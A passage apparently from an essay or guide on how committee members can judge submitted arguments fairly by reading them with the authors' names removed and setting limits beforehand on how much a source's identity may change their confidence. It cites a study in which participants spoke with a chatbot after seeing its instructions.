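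This has three advantages. The label can't affect how carefully members read, which may have been the problem for the participants who believed a human had written the comments. Recording the adjustment beforehand also limits how much dislike of the source can lower a member's estimate. If the member who would have divided the odds by 10 had set 2 as the most they would divide by, they would have ended at 60%, not 23%. Finally, members can confine the adjustment to the parts they listed as ones they could not check. Learning that the donation argument came from a lobbyist would then affect their confidence in Premises 2 and 4 but not in the step to the conclusion.

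The method works less well for testimony. A member can't sensibly say how likely Premise 2 is without some idea of who conducted the interviews. At best, they can assume a typical source and treat the figure as provisional, or give a separate figure for each source they consider possible.

Reading a persuasive text before learning about its source can also leave an impression that later information doesn't remove. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the chatbot's instructions before they talked to it. They might have found it harder to discount what it said if they had learned about the instructions only afterwards. Members should therefore learn about a source before reading if they have reason to expect a skilled attempt to mislead them, especially if they know too little about the subject to notice what is missing.

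Removing the names may not hide the source either. Nearly all the participants in the unlabelled group recognized the chatbot as an AI, and members of a small committee may recognize a colleague by their favourite examples. A member who guesses wrong may adjust for a source that had nothing to do with the argument.

Finally, if the committee receives 200 submissions in a week, its secretary can reasonably use the sources to decide which ones to read closely. But a secretary who always passes over unknown authors will never discover that one of them is reliable. Reading a few submissions at random, with the names removed, would give some of those authors a chance and show the secretary whether the usual choices are better than the submissions passed over.
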